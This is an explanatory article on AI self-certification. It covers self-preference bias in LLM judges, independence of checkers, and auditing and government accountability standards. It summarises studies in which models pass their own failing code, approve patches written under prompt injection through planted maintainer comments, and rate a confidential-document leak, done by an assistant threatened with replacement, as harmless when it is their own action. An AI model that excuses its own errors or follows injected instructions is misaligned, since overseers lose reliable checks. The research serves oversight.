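# Why AI systems should not certify their own outputs: self-evaluation, human ownership and release decisions for AI-assisted work

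## What does it mean for an AI system to certify its own work?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write software, research papers, court filings and safety tests, and the people who use them often ask the same model whether the result is good enough. The model's answer is a self-evaluation, a judgement of the quality, correctness or safety of its own work. Self-certification happens when somebody lets the work take effect on the basis of that judgement instead of checking the work. Courts, accountants and government offices restrict self-certification by people, and much of the debate about AI concerns how far their reasons apply to AI.

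For example, suppose an online shop refunds the wrong amount when a customer has used a discount code. A developer gives the bug report to a coding agent, a language model that can read a codebase, edit files and run commands. The agent rewrites the refund function, writes four tests, runs them, reports that all four pass and marks the patch (the code change) ready to merge into the code the shop runs on. But suppose the agent misread the bug report and thought the shop owed the customer the list price, when it owes only what the customer paid. Because the agent wrote the tests from the same misreading, they also check for the list price, so its report that all four pass is accurate even though the patch is wrong.

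### Producing, checking, certifying, releasing

The example combines four distinct acts. Producing is writing the patch. Checking is collecting evidence about whether it works, by running tests or rereading the code. Certifying is stating that the patch meets a standard, when others will rely on that statement without checking again. Releasing is letting the patch take effect, here by merging it.

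The agent produced the patch and checked it. Whether it also certified the patch depends on what people do next. If the developer treats "ready to merge" as one more piece of information and then examines the patch, nobody has certified it yet. If the developer merges because of the label, the label serves as a certificate, whatever the company that built the agent intended. If the team has set its system to merge everything with that label, the agent also makes the release decision.

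GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, separates checking from certifying in its settings. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that every review by Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, includes an "approval assessment" of whether a proposed change looks ready. This assessment does not count toward the approvals a project requires before merging. Administrators can separately let Copilot submit an approval that does count, and can restrict that power to certain files, but it is off by default. The same verdict from Copilot can therefore be a check or a certificate, depending on what the administrator has allowed.

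### What a passing check is worth

A self-check can still be good evidence. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied about 6,000 attempts by eight openly available models at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects that uses hidden tests to decide whether a fix works. When an agent ran the project's tests on its patch and they passed, the patch still failed the hidden tests about 30% of the time. None of the eight models was at the frontier, and they mostly ran with extended reasoning switched off, so stronger systems may well do better. A passing self-check is informative, but a 70% success rate is too low for code that handles a shop's refunds, for example.

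The agents did not simply wave their own work through, either. When the experimenters asked an agent, at its first passing test, whether it wanted to submit, it said yes in 6–7% of 439 cases. Yet in 61–72% of the cases where it carried on, its patch already passed the hidden tests. That self-evaluation erred toward caution, which costs computing time. A check can go wrong in two directions:

| | The work is good | The work is bad |
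|---|---|---|
| The check passes it | Correct acceptance | False acceptance: the shop starts paying out wrong refunds |
| The check fails it | False rejection: a sound fix sits unused, or the agent reworks it for nothing | Correct rejection |

The check may be a test, a person or a model judge, which is a language model that scores outputs or chooses between them. Model judges have shown biases in experiments, including a preference for their own writing.

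People measure false acceptance either as the share of bad work that a check passes or as the share of passed work that is bad, and the two are easy to confuse. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, reports the second measure for a set-up close to the refund example. In that set-up, a model wrote the patches and a program generated the tests. Among patches that passed those tests, 50 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 229 and 58 of GPT-4o's 176 failed other tests that the experimenters had held back. Both models are now old. When the models then revised their code against the generated tests, more patches passed, and the share of passing patches that were bad rose from 21.8% to 25.5% for Claude and from 33.0% to 35.9% for GPT-4o.

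The two forms come apart because the second depends on how much bad work arrives in the first place. Let $b$ be the share of incoming patches that are bad, $f$ the share of bad patches the check passes, and $g$ the share of good patches it passes. Then the bad share among accepted patches is

$$\frac{bf}{bf+(1-b)g}.$$

Suppose a check passes every good patch and one in five bad ones. If half of all patches are bad, one accepted patch in six is bad. If only one patch in twenty is bad, the same check lets through about one bad patch in every hundred it accepts. So a self-check will look better as the model producing the work improves, even if it catches no larger share of the errors. It might catch a smaller share, because the mistakes a strong model still makes are plausibly the ones it is worst placed to notice. For the misread bug report, $f$ is 1, because no number of further tests based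 on the same reading would expose the mistake.

Developers try to reduce $f$ by changing how the agent reviews its work. A prompt printed in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) instructs the agent, after it submits a patch, to act as a hostile reviewer and derive the correct result from the bug report before looking again at what the patch returns. The stated reason is that wrong patches most often survive review when the reviewer takes the expected answer from the current code. This advice is sensible and would catch many lazy tests, but it helps with the refund only if the agent reads the report differently the second time.

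The table's columns also assume that somebody knows whether the work is good, which is not always true. In one study that Wu and colleagues describe, reviewers examined 77 patches whose behaviour differed from the developers' own fixes. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and left 51 as uncertain. Sometimes the standard is unwritten. The problem statement of *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) concerns patches that follow the instructions and pass the tests but break an unwritten business rule, until a subject expert spots the violation. For example, a shop might refund discounted goods only as store credit, and only the finance manager might know this.

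### How far the checker stands from the producer

An organization that wants more than an agent's own assessment of its work can make the checker more independent of the producer. The options differ in what the checker and producer still share.

| Who or what checks the patch | What still ties it to the producer |
|---|---|
| The same model, in the same conversation | The same weights (the numbers that training sets), the same request and the agent's own earlier reasoning |
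| The same model, in a new conversation | The same weights, without the record of how the patch came about |
| Another model of the same family | The same company and probably much of the same training |
| Another company's model | Possibly overlapping training data, and the same ambiguous bug report |
| A mechanical test | Nothing when it runs; the producer's reading of the task, if the producer wrote it |
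| A person | The agent's summary, if the person starts from that |
| An outside body | The information the producer's company hands over, and often its fee |

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) divides a reviewing model's independence from the producing model into four parts. The reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work, has no memory of earlier rounds of review, is not subordinate to the producer, and is a different model. A new conversation with the same model meets the first condition but not the last. It seems to help somewhat. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song found that a review in a fresh session beat a second look in the same session but did not reliably beat a single self-review.

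Checks lower in the table are not always safer. A mechanical test that the agent wrote can be less independent than a rival company's model, and occasionally a test is hardly separate at all. Wu and colleagues describe an early automatic repair experiment on the interpreter for PHP, a programming language, in which the test set-up let the patched interpreter take part in judging its own tests. They also don't label any check simply "independent". Hiding the tests until the agent has finished provides one kind of separation, but the tests can still contain the same misreading as the agent's work, and a hidden test by a human developer may have appeared in the model's training data.

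An outside reviewer also starts with less knowledge. The model in the original conversation has the developer's request and the constraints that came up along the way, while an outsider has to find them out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for whole companies. AI developers have deep access to their own systems but little credibility when "checking their own homework", while outside assessors have the credibility but often lack the access. The paper calls for auditors with access to non-public information to verify specific claims and evaluate systems and practices against standards. It grades such audits in four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust. By its account, current practice peaks at the lowest level, the top two are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

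Even an outside auditor has to be paid by someone, and in financial auditing that is the company being audited. Two commissioners of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, wrote in *Who Watches the Watchers?* that audit clients "hire and pay their own watchdogs".

### Reliability and authority

Disputes about machine-approved work tend to mix up two questions. The first is reliability, or how often the check errs, which experiments can measure. The second is authority, or who may accept the remaining errors and who answers for them.

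Say the shop measures its agent and finds one bad patch in every hundred that the agent passes. Somebody at the shop still has to decide whether that rate is tolerable for refunds, which the shop can correct the following week, because measuring the agent can't settle it. The accountable owner is the person or body that makes this release decision, can refuse release, and answers for the result. Reliability and authority are separate questions and can have different answers in the same case. A developer who merges a patch without reading it settles who authorised the release but adds nothing to reliability. If a check is excellent but nobody owns it, a customer with a wrong refund has no one to take it up with. The claim that the owner should be a person or an organisation, and never the model, needs a separate argument.

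Institutions faced both questions long before computers. Roman law held that no one may judge their own case, and the English jurist Edward Coke gave the maxim its Latin form, *nemo judex in causa sua*, in the seventeenth century. Some courts enforce it even when there is only an appearance of bias, so a judge who would have ruled fairly must still step aside. The maxim therefore cannot rest only on doubts about the judge's reliability.

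Accounting turned the idea into a procedure called segregation of duties. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, sets internal control rules for federal agencies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). Changes to an agency's software must be authorised, documented, tested and independently reviewed. GAO also tells managers to consider dividing the design, testing and introduction of new systems so that no individual controls every critical stage. The coding agent in the refund example designs and tests the change, and with automatic merging it introduces the change too. GAO rates automated controls as generally more reliable than manual ones, because they are less open to human error, so these rules don't reflect a distrust of machines. GAO acknowledges that colluding employees can defeat the separation, and it allows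 other safeguards where an office has too few people to divide the work.

The rule is stricter for auditors of listed companies. The SEC staff statement *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence* (2022) lists four warning signs: a conflicting interest, auditing one's own work, acting as the client's management, and acting as the client's advocate. Auditing one's own work combines two of the acts above, producing and checking, while acting as management combines checking and releasing. The test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. In its 2000 release adopting the rule, the SEC explained that independence is a state of mind, which outsiders can generally judge only from external facts.

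Judging a checker's independence by what it shares with the producer is convenient for AI, because nobody has to settle whether a model in any sense wants its patch to pass. The comparison with auditing is still imperfect, since much of the case against self-auditing rests on money and careers, and a language model isn't paid. The concern about shared errors applies directly to AI, but the profit motive belongs to the company that trained the model.

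The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, considered self-assessment by companies in its March 2024 recommendations on AI accountability, which it published after asking for public comments. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of that report, NTIA recognised that developers have access to their systems, that their internal methods were more mature than outside ones, and that independent assessments often start from internal ones. It also acknowledged that forcing companies to publish internal findings could make them look less hard for problems. But it called self-assessments "unlikely to be sufficient", since organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would, and quoted a comment from the engineering body IEEE that letting developers certify their own software is "a clear conflict of interest".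 NTIA recommended that audits confirm, among other things, that there is internal review by a decision-maker who has enough power and is not directly involved in building or running the system.

That last item is a matter of authority, which NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* keeps distinct from measurement. The report treats accountability as "a chain of inputs linked to consequences". Documentation and evaluations are inputs, while the consequences come from regulation, market pressure and legal liability. Without those consequences, even an accurate evaluation does not bind anyone.

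Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, objected to the NTIA report on the day it was published, in *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF. Omaar wanted policy to encourage firms to hire more AI developers and engineers, not more "auditors and lawyers", and preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster. These objections concern cost and compulsion. They don't rebut the point that a company may go easy on itself, and a voluntary framework could include an outside check as easily as a law could.

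The Center had also told NTIA that regulators should concentrate on the operators who put a system to use, because operators make the decisions that matter most to the public. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), NTIA held both developers and operators accountable according to their roles, and added that some systems should have an independent evaluation before they go into use. In the refund case, the model's maker is better placed to know how often the agent misreads a bug report, while the shop knows what it owes its customers.

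## Do models favour their own work when they judge it?

Language models often rate their own writing above that of other models. Researchers call this self-preference only when the rating is higher than the work deserves, which makes the effect hard to measure. Suppose the coding agent from the refund example prefers its own patch to another model's. It may be biased, or its patch may be better. It may also have misread the bug report, in which case it would approve any patch based on the same misreading, whoever wrote it.

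Each explanation calls for a different response. Hiding the author might reduce a bias, but it does not help a judge that cannot do the task, and a judge that picks the better patch needs no correction. Counting how often a model votes for itself does not distinguish between these cases.

### Recognising one's own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposes that models favour their own text because they recognise it, and tests this on summaries of news articles. Models were asked to pick out their own summaries and, separately, to say which of two summaries was better. They could often recognise their own text and tended to prefer it, and those that were better at recognition showed a stronger preference. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) strengthened both recognition and preference. If recognition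 causes the preference, deleting the author's name will not remove it, because models can still recognise their own style.

But a summary has no single right answer. A model that writes better summaries than its rivals should win most comparisons, so a high share of votes for itself could be fair. General ability could also explain both why a model recognises its own work and why it prefers it, although the fine-tuning result is some evidence against this.

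### Deserved and undeserved votes

Using tasks whose answers a program can check avoids part of this problem. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths problems, factual multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks. Each judge compared every pair twice, with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first.

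Models that did better at a task also judged it better, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. They also voted for their own answers more often, and those votes were mostly justified. When Qwen2.5-72B, Alibaba's largest model in the test, voted for its own maths answer and only one of the two answers was right, its own was right about 97% of the time.

However, when Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and the rival's was right, the model still chose its own in 86% of the maths comparisons and 73% of the factual ones. This is consistent with the earlier result because the model was seldom wrong, but a self-check is meant to catch the cases where it was.

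Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, show how an average can hide those cases. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, $d$ the rate at which it votes for itself in those comparisons, and $u$ the rate at which it votes for itself in all the others. A perfect judge would vote for itself in a share $a$ of comparisons. The excess over that is

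$$\underbrace{(1-a)\,u}_{\text{unearned credit}}-\underbrace{a\,(1-d)}_{\text{unrecognised merit}}.$$

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 80% of comparisons, and the judge votes for itself in 95% of those and in half of the rest. Its unearned credit is 10 percentage points and its unrecognised merit is 4, so its overall excess is only 6 points, even though it picks its own answer half the time when that answer is worse.

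### The author or the question?

A high $u$ still does not prove that authorship matters. All the comparisons in $u$ come from questions on which the judge did badly, and a judge that could not solve a problem will probably also struggle to recognise a right answer to it, so it may be guessing.

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this. For each question the judge got wrong, they found another model that had also got it wrong, and asked the judge to compare that model's wrong answer with the same better answer. The question is as hard as before, but the judge's own answer is no longer in the comparison. They then subtracted the judge's rate of voting for the other model's wrong answer from its rate of voting for its own. Across four earlier experimental designs, 16 models and nine datasets, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. In 44% of the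 experiments, it left no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers.

The remaining effect varies by task. Almost none of it remained on maths, and about a tenth remained on short programming tasks. On MMLU, a set of factual multiple-choice questions, seven of the eleven models still showed a statistically significant preference for their own wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B's rate there fell from 62% to 19 points above the control. Larger models generally kept more of the effect, but some of these figures rest on little data. Qwen2.5-72B kept 20 points on maths, for example, but it got only 20 maths questions wrong.

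The control also changed the result on news summaries, where the debate began. On one of the two news collections from the 2024 study, GPT-4 had given its own inferior summaries a 49% chance of winning, which was about 18 points lower than the chance it gave other models' inferior summaries. This rerun relied on GPT-5 to decide which summary was better, after the experimenters had tuned its instructions on a small sample that people had checked. The rerun weakens the original finding considerably, but GPT-5's judgement of summary quality isn't reliable enough to reverse it.

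The control arguably subtracts too much for someone deciding whether to trust a self-check, because an agent reviewing its own bad work is always judging questions it could not answer. If the agent passes the wrong refund patch, the shop loses the same money whether the agent favoured its own work or couldn't see the fault. The cause does affect the remedy, because if no self-preference remains after the control, hiding the author will not help, and neither will a second judge that fails on the same questions.

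### Scoring against a rubric

Organisations increasingly score work against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria such as "contains no commas". A judge that answers one narrow question at a time has less room for taste, so it might show less self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with twelve models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model served as both author and judge.

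Their measure starts from the criteria that a piece of work fails. Let $O(J,G)$ be the share of those failures, in work by model $G$, that judge $J$ wrongly marks as met. This is the false acceptance rate $f$ from the refund example, worked out separately for each author. The ratio compares the judge's rate on its own work with its average rate on work by the $n$ models outside its family:

$$R(J)=\frac{O(J,J)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{G}O(J,G)}.$$

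A judge that is equally lenient towards its own work and other models' work scores 1, however lenient it is. A score of 2 means it passes its own failures at twice the rate it passes other models' failures.

The largest ratios came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Each hidden test became a criterion, and the judge had to predict whether a piece of code would pass it.

| Judge | Own failed tests it marked as passed | Rate for unrelated models' failed tests | Ratio |
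|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 128 of 337 (38%) | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 115 of 578 (20%) | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 532 of 1,849 (29%) | 13.0% | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 253 of 853 (30%) | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,172 of 1,962 (60%) | 61.5% | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60 of 953 (6%) | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is so high partly because it passed very few of the other models' failures, which makes the denominator tiny. It was the most accurate judge in the study, right about 97% of all test outcomes, but it still passed 38% of its own failures, and that figure is more useful than the ratio. Gemma 3 12B has a ratio close to 1, but it passed about 60% of all models' failures, including its own, so a model that doesn't favour its own work can still be useless as a judge.

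The effect was much weaker on simple instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically distinguishable from 1. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 2.5, based on 32 of its own failures, seven of which it passed.

Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria that doctors might dispute, such as whether an answer communicates well. A program can't check such criteria, so the reference was a majority vote of five large models. GPT-5 scored its own answers between four and five points too high on a 100-point scale, after allowing for its general leniency, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly eleven points too high. Meta's two Llama 4 models scored their own answers more harshly than other models' answers. Criteria about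 communication and emergency referrals increased self-preference more than most, but those estimates have wide margins of error.

### What the controls leave

A strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, so any judge would find them harder to catch. To allow for that, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one rival at a time and counted only the tests that both had failed. GPT-5 still passed its own failures about 5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and about 12 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's. The ranges are wide (3 to 13 and 6 to 39), but both lie well above 1. A similar control for hard questions removed nearly all of the effect on maths, but here much of it remains. The difference may come from the newer and stronger models, or from the task, since long code is hard to check by reading.

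Length explains part of this self-preference. The experimenters sorted each judge's own outputs into four groups by length. On code, the combined ratio for all twelve judges was 0.90 in the shortest group and 5.32 in the longest, so the judges showed no visible self-preference on the shortest programs. On the medical conversations, the ratio rose only from 0.96 to 1.10.

Another possible explanation is that a model favours text it finds predictable, as its own text usually is. Researchers measure this with perplexity, a score that is low when a model would have expected the words it reads. Among the most predictable outputs, where a judge compares its own work with other models' equally familiar work, the ratio on code was still 1.48. It was 1.03 on the medical conversations and slightly below 1 on simple instructions. The experimenters could conclude little about less predictable text, because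 few of a judge's own outputs fell into that group.

Self-recognition separated the cases most clearly. The experimenters asked each judge whether it had written a given output. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for its own outputs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not. On the medical conversations the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78, and on simple instructions they were nearly the same, at 1.16 and 1.09. This supports the 2024 account, at least for code. It does not show whether recognition leads a judge to favour the code or the reverse, since a judge might claim code as its own because the code looks right to it. The tests of familiarity and recognition covered only the nine models with openly available weights, so they do not explain GPT-5's result.

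### A model's own mistakes

The most direct evidence on self-checking comes from medical images. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models that can read images, using questions about medical pictures, such as where an abnormality lies. It then showed the same model the image, the question and the proposed answer in a new conversation and asked whether the answer was correct. The models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average. In 27 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, they were more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

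This could be plain leniency, so the experimenters had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model wrote them. They corrected for how lenient each judge was and for how easily each model's errors fooled judges in general. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. The odds are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting. For a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 means accepting about 70% of its own, and 8.53 means about 90%.

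This matters more than a general preference for one's own work. A model that slightly preferred its own style among correct answers would distort a ranking, but nobody would receive a wrong answer because of it. In self-certification, the same model produces and judges the work, so every mistake it needs to catch is its own.

The cause looks more like a repeated mistake than favouritism. When Jin and colleagues asked the models to answer again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, 79.0% of the new answers matched or were compatible with the old error. When the researchers swapped the image for a similar but different one, the models still accepted 66.4% of the answers they had wrongly accepted and 70.4% of those they had rightly accepted, so their verdicts depended only loosely on the image. Question difficulty may also explain part of the effect, even after the correction for lenient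 judges and plausible errors, because a judge's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, while the other models' errors include some from questions it could answer.

Mistakes of this kind persisted when the models used their own verdicts as feedback for five rounds of self-correction. Depending on the dataset, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers ended up both wrong and accepted, and at most 6% ended up corrected. Models can make these mistakes without deliberately misreporting.

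### Judging against people's preferences

Human opinion is the natural reference for open-ended writing. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected people's preferences for 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, including English, Urdu and Yoruba, and compared them with the choices of twelve model judges. Model judges differ from people in many ways, such as favouring longer answers, so the study also used six control judges from outside the model families in question. For example, if people chose a model's responses 50% of the time, a related judge 66% and the controls 55%, self-preference would be the 11-point difference between the related judge and the controls.

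The experiment covered twelve pairings of a judge with responses from its own model or model family. Nine showed self-preference, ranging from 5.2 to 11.0 points, with the highest figure coming from GPT-5 judging answers by the older GPT-4. Self-preference was strongest for overall quality and naturalness, and weakest for safety. Judges assessed text from exactly their own model in only two pairings. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points, while Llama 3.3 70B marked its own down by 3.2. GPT-4o-mini also marked down GPT-4's answers, so belonging to the same family does not reliably predict self-preference. A single annotator labelled each pair before a reviewer checked it, so the human reference is less reliable than a panel's would be.

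Some models favour their own answers and others favour those of other models, even when the answers are of roughly equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had two strong models score the answers of 20 other models to 100 everyday requests, and kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed almost no difference. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of the pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19%, against 42%.

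A model that marks itself down isn't necessarily biased. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have marked its own answers down for faults that both scoring models missed. The two models' scores agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.66), and some pairs they scored as equal may not have been equal. On deliberately difficult cases, their sorting of pairs into equal and unequal matched that of three human experts 79.8% of the time. Still, the result counts against any claim that language models as a class favour themselves.

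### Accepting corrections

A model could also show self-preference by rejecting changes to its own work. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested four mid-tier models with instructions that a program can check, such as including a certain word. They paired each of 85 drafts that broke an instruction with an edit that the program had confirmed fixed the error. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit inside its original conversation, and a model from a different family made the same decision without seeing that conversation.

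The authors rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the outsiders rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points is the opposite of self-preference, but the plausible range, from −12.9 to +2.7 points, includes zero. In 38 of the 39 cases where an author rejected an edit, the stated reason was a fault in the edit, for example that the inserted name spoiled a limerick's rhyme.

The test is well designed for its purpose, since a program decided what counted as a good edit, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about self-certification. The outsiders rejected anywhere from 9% to 44% of the edits, depending on the group of drafts, so the gaps for individual models mean little. More importantly, every edit was good and arrived ready-made, so the author never had to find its own mistake, and a model that accepted everything would have looked unbiased. The experiment therefore measures resistance to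 correction, not failure to notice that a correction is needed. It also leaves open whether models favour an action because the conversation presents it as their own, which is known as self-attribution bias.

### Attempts to reduce it

The most aggressive remedy is steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal signals while it runs to push its behaviour in one direction. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small Llama model that compared its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5. Three other models decided which of its votes for itself were deserved. Three of the four steering methods reversed 97% of the undeserved votes, but the four methods also reversed between 47% and 93% of the deserved ones. Such a vector pushes the judge away from its own text regardless of quality. Fine-tuning reversed 49%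 of the undeserved votes and 11% of the deserved ones. A written reminder about self-preference reversed none of the undeserved votes.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict has worked better, though not at lowering the ratio. Chen and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made judges less likely to back their own wrong answers over right ones, and that models trained for long reasoning did so least often. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control and got inconsistent results, with some Qwen models becoming more biased. Results from Pombal and colleagues suggest how both findings can be true. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked simple instructions with more reasoning, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92% and its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. Reasoning seems to have made it a better judge overall, but it improved more at judging other models' work than its own.

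Splitting the judgement into parts reduces the bias somewhat. Yang, Hu and colleagues had strongly biased judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Taking the answer that won on most of these criteria reduced the bias by a reported 31.5% on average. Using several judges also helps. In the rubric study, a majority vote of five judges from different model families cut the ratio on GPT-5's code from about 20 to 4.2.

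Jin and colleagues built a method for medical images that targets repeated mistakes. The model answers the question again without seeing its earlier answer. If the two answers differ, the model states which visual detail would decide between them. A new conversation, with both answers hidden, then records that detail from the image, and the original answer stands only if the detail supports it. This cut false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points more than the best method that only hid the earlier answer. An early version caught 23.9% of the false acceptances but also revoked 12.1% of the correct ones. The method cannot catch an error that the fresh answer repeats, because the two answers then agree.

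### Where the effect is large, small or unproven

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest once one compares similar tasks.

| Kind of judgement | Self-preference after controls |
|---|---|
| Reading long code to predict test results | Large for GPT-5, smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, absent for some open models |
| Factual multiple-choice questions | Moderate in the larger of the older open models |
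| Questions about medical images | Large in small models, but how much comes from authorship and how much from difficulty is unproven |
| Open-ended answers | Often 5 to 11 points against human choices, with some models marking themselves down |
| Maths problems | Small, although judges still back many of their own wrong answers |
| Simple checkable instructions | Small or undetectable |
| News summaries | Unproven, because the 2024 result did not survive the control for difficulty |

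It is also unclear whether the effect grows with models' ability. Larger models kept more of it in several of these experiments, but none of the judges is among the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

Whatever the cause, a model's error rate when judging other models' work is a poor guide to its error rate when judging its own. A team that had tested GPT-5 as a code reviewer only on other companies' models would have expected it to miss about one failed test in fifty, but it missed more than one in three in its own code.

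## Does a new conversation or a second model make the check independent?

A coding agent usually reviews its patch in the conversation where it wrote it. The relevant files are already there, and whoever runs the model saves money by reusing earlier computation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy this loses. They kept an action the same and changed only its place in the conversation, so a difference in ratings could not come from the action's quality or style.

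### One patch in three places

In the same-turn condition, the model wrote a patch and rated it within one response. In the previous-turn condition, the patch appeared in the transcript as the model's earlier response, and the user then asked for a rating. For comparison, the experimenters opened a new conversation and put the patch in the user's message, as if someone had submitted it for review.

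The study used four collections of actions. The first held fixes for real bugs from SWE-bench, which the projects' own tests sorted into passing and failing. The second held patches written under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The experimenters planted code comments that posed as a maintainer's notes and asked for something insecure, and they kept only the patches in which the model complied. The third described 200 situations on a computer, half of them phishing or scam emails, with actions fixed in advance. The fourth simulated an office where an assistant under threat of replacement could leak confidential documents by email. The raters were ten models by the study's count (its list names eleven), from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

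For the bug fixes, the measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A perfect rater scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, but when the patch was visibly the rater's own, it was 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same turn. These figures come from a single comparison using GPT-5's patches, not an average over the models. The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones. If every rating had risen equally, it would have stayed the same.

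In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the malicious comment when the conversation implied that they had written the patch. Some individual ratings flipped. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Flips in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Every model showed the effect in at least one setting, but not every model showed it in all of them.

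### What a label does

Telling a model that it wrote the patch did not have the same effect. In fresh conversations, Khullar and colleagues told the model that it had written the insecure patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Average risk scores typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Large shifts appeared only when the patch was in the model's own part of the conversation, and mostly when the model really had written it. When the experimenters put another model's patch there, the shift was much smaller or vanished.

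The study did not establish why. One plausible explanation is that a label is just another remark in the user's message, so the model still treats the patch as something to examine. When the patch appears in the model's own turn, the model is continuing a transcript in which it already chose that patch, and training that rewards consistency would favour a rating that fits the choice. If so, longer reasoning would not help, because it starts from the same transcript. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4 on insecure code, a larger reasoning budget had no consistent effect.

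Later work suggests that labels matter somewhat more. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model picked sets of 20 story ingredients from a shared pool of 200 pre-written sentences, so no set contained any model's own prose. The models then scored the sets for qualities such as originality and coherence. Sets that the prompt called "your own selection" scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale, depending on the quality, than the same sets attributed to another language model. This happened regardless of who had picked the set, and the bias ran in the same direction for all ten judges.

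The two results are closer than they look, because half a point out of ten is about as large as the shifts Chae and colleagues found. They also show that the shift has a consistent direction, at least on a task with no right answer to anchor the scores. For code that either works or doesn't, the evidence still suggests that the patch's position is the main problem.

Labels that say who wrote something also seem to be losing influence over models, and they can strengthen an objection as well as the work under review. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), researchers planted a position that a model had not preferred and attributed it to various sources. Models adopted the position more often when it carried their own name than when it carried another AI's, by 31 to 74 percentage points among older models and 5 to 27 among newer ones. But in *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models abandoned an answer 7.1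 percentage points more often, on average, when they were told that the argument against it was their own earlier work.

### Why fixed test examples miss the problem

A company that wants a model to monitor its own actions will normally test it first on examples with known answers, written by other models or people. Khullar and colleagues found little bias in that case. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the same-turn and previous-turn formats. A developer would conclude from this that the convenient format doesn't reduce accuracy, and might set the system to merge anything rated 8 or higher. In use, the model would be rating its own patches, so its bad ones would score higher than the test suggested and more of them would clear the threshold.

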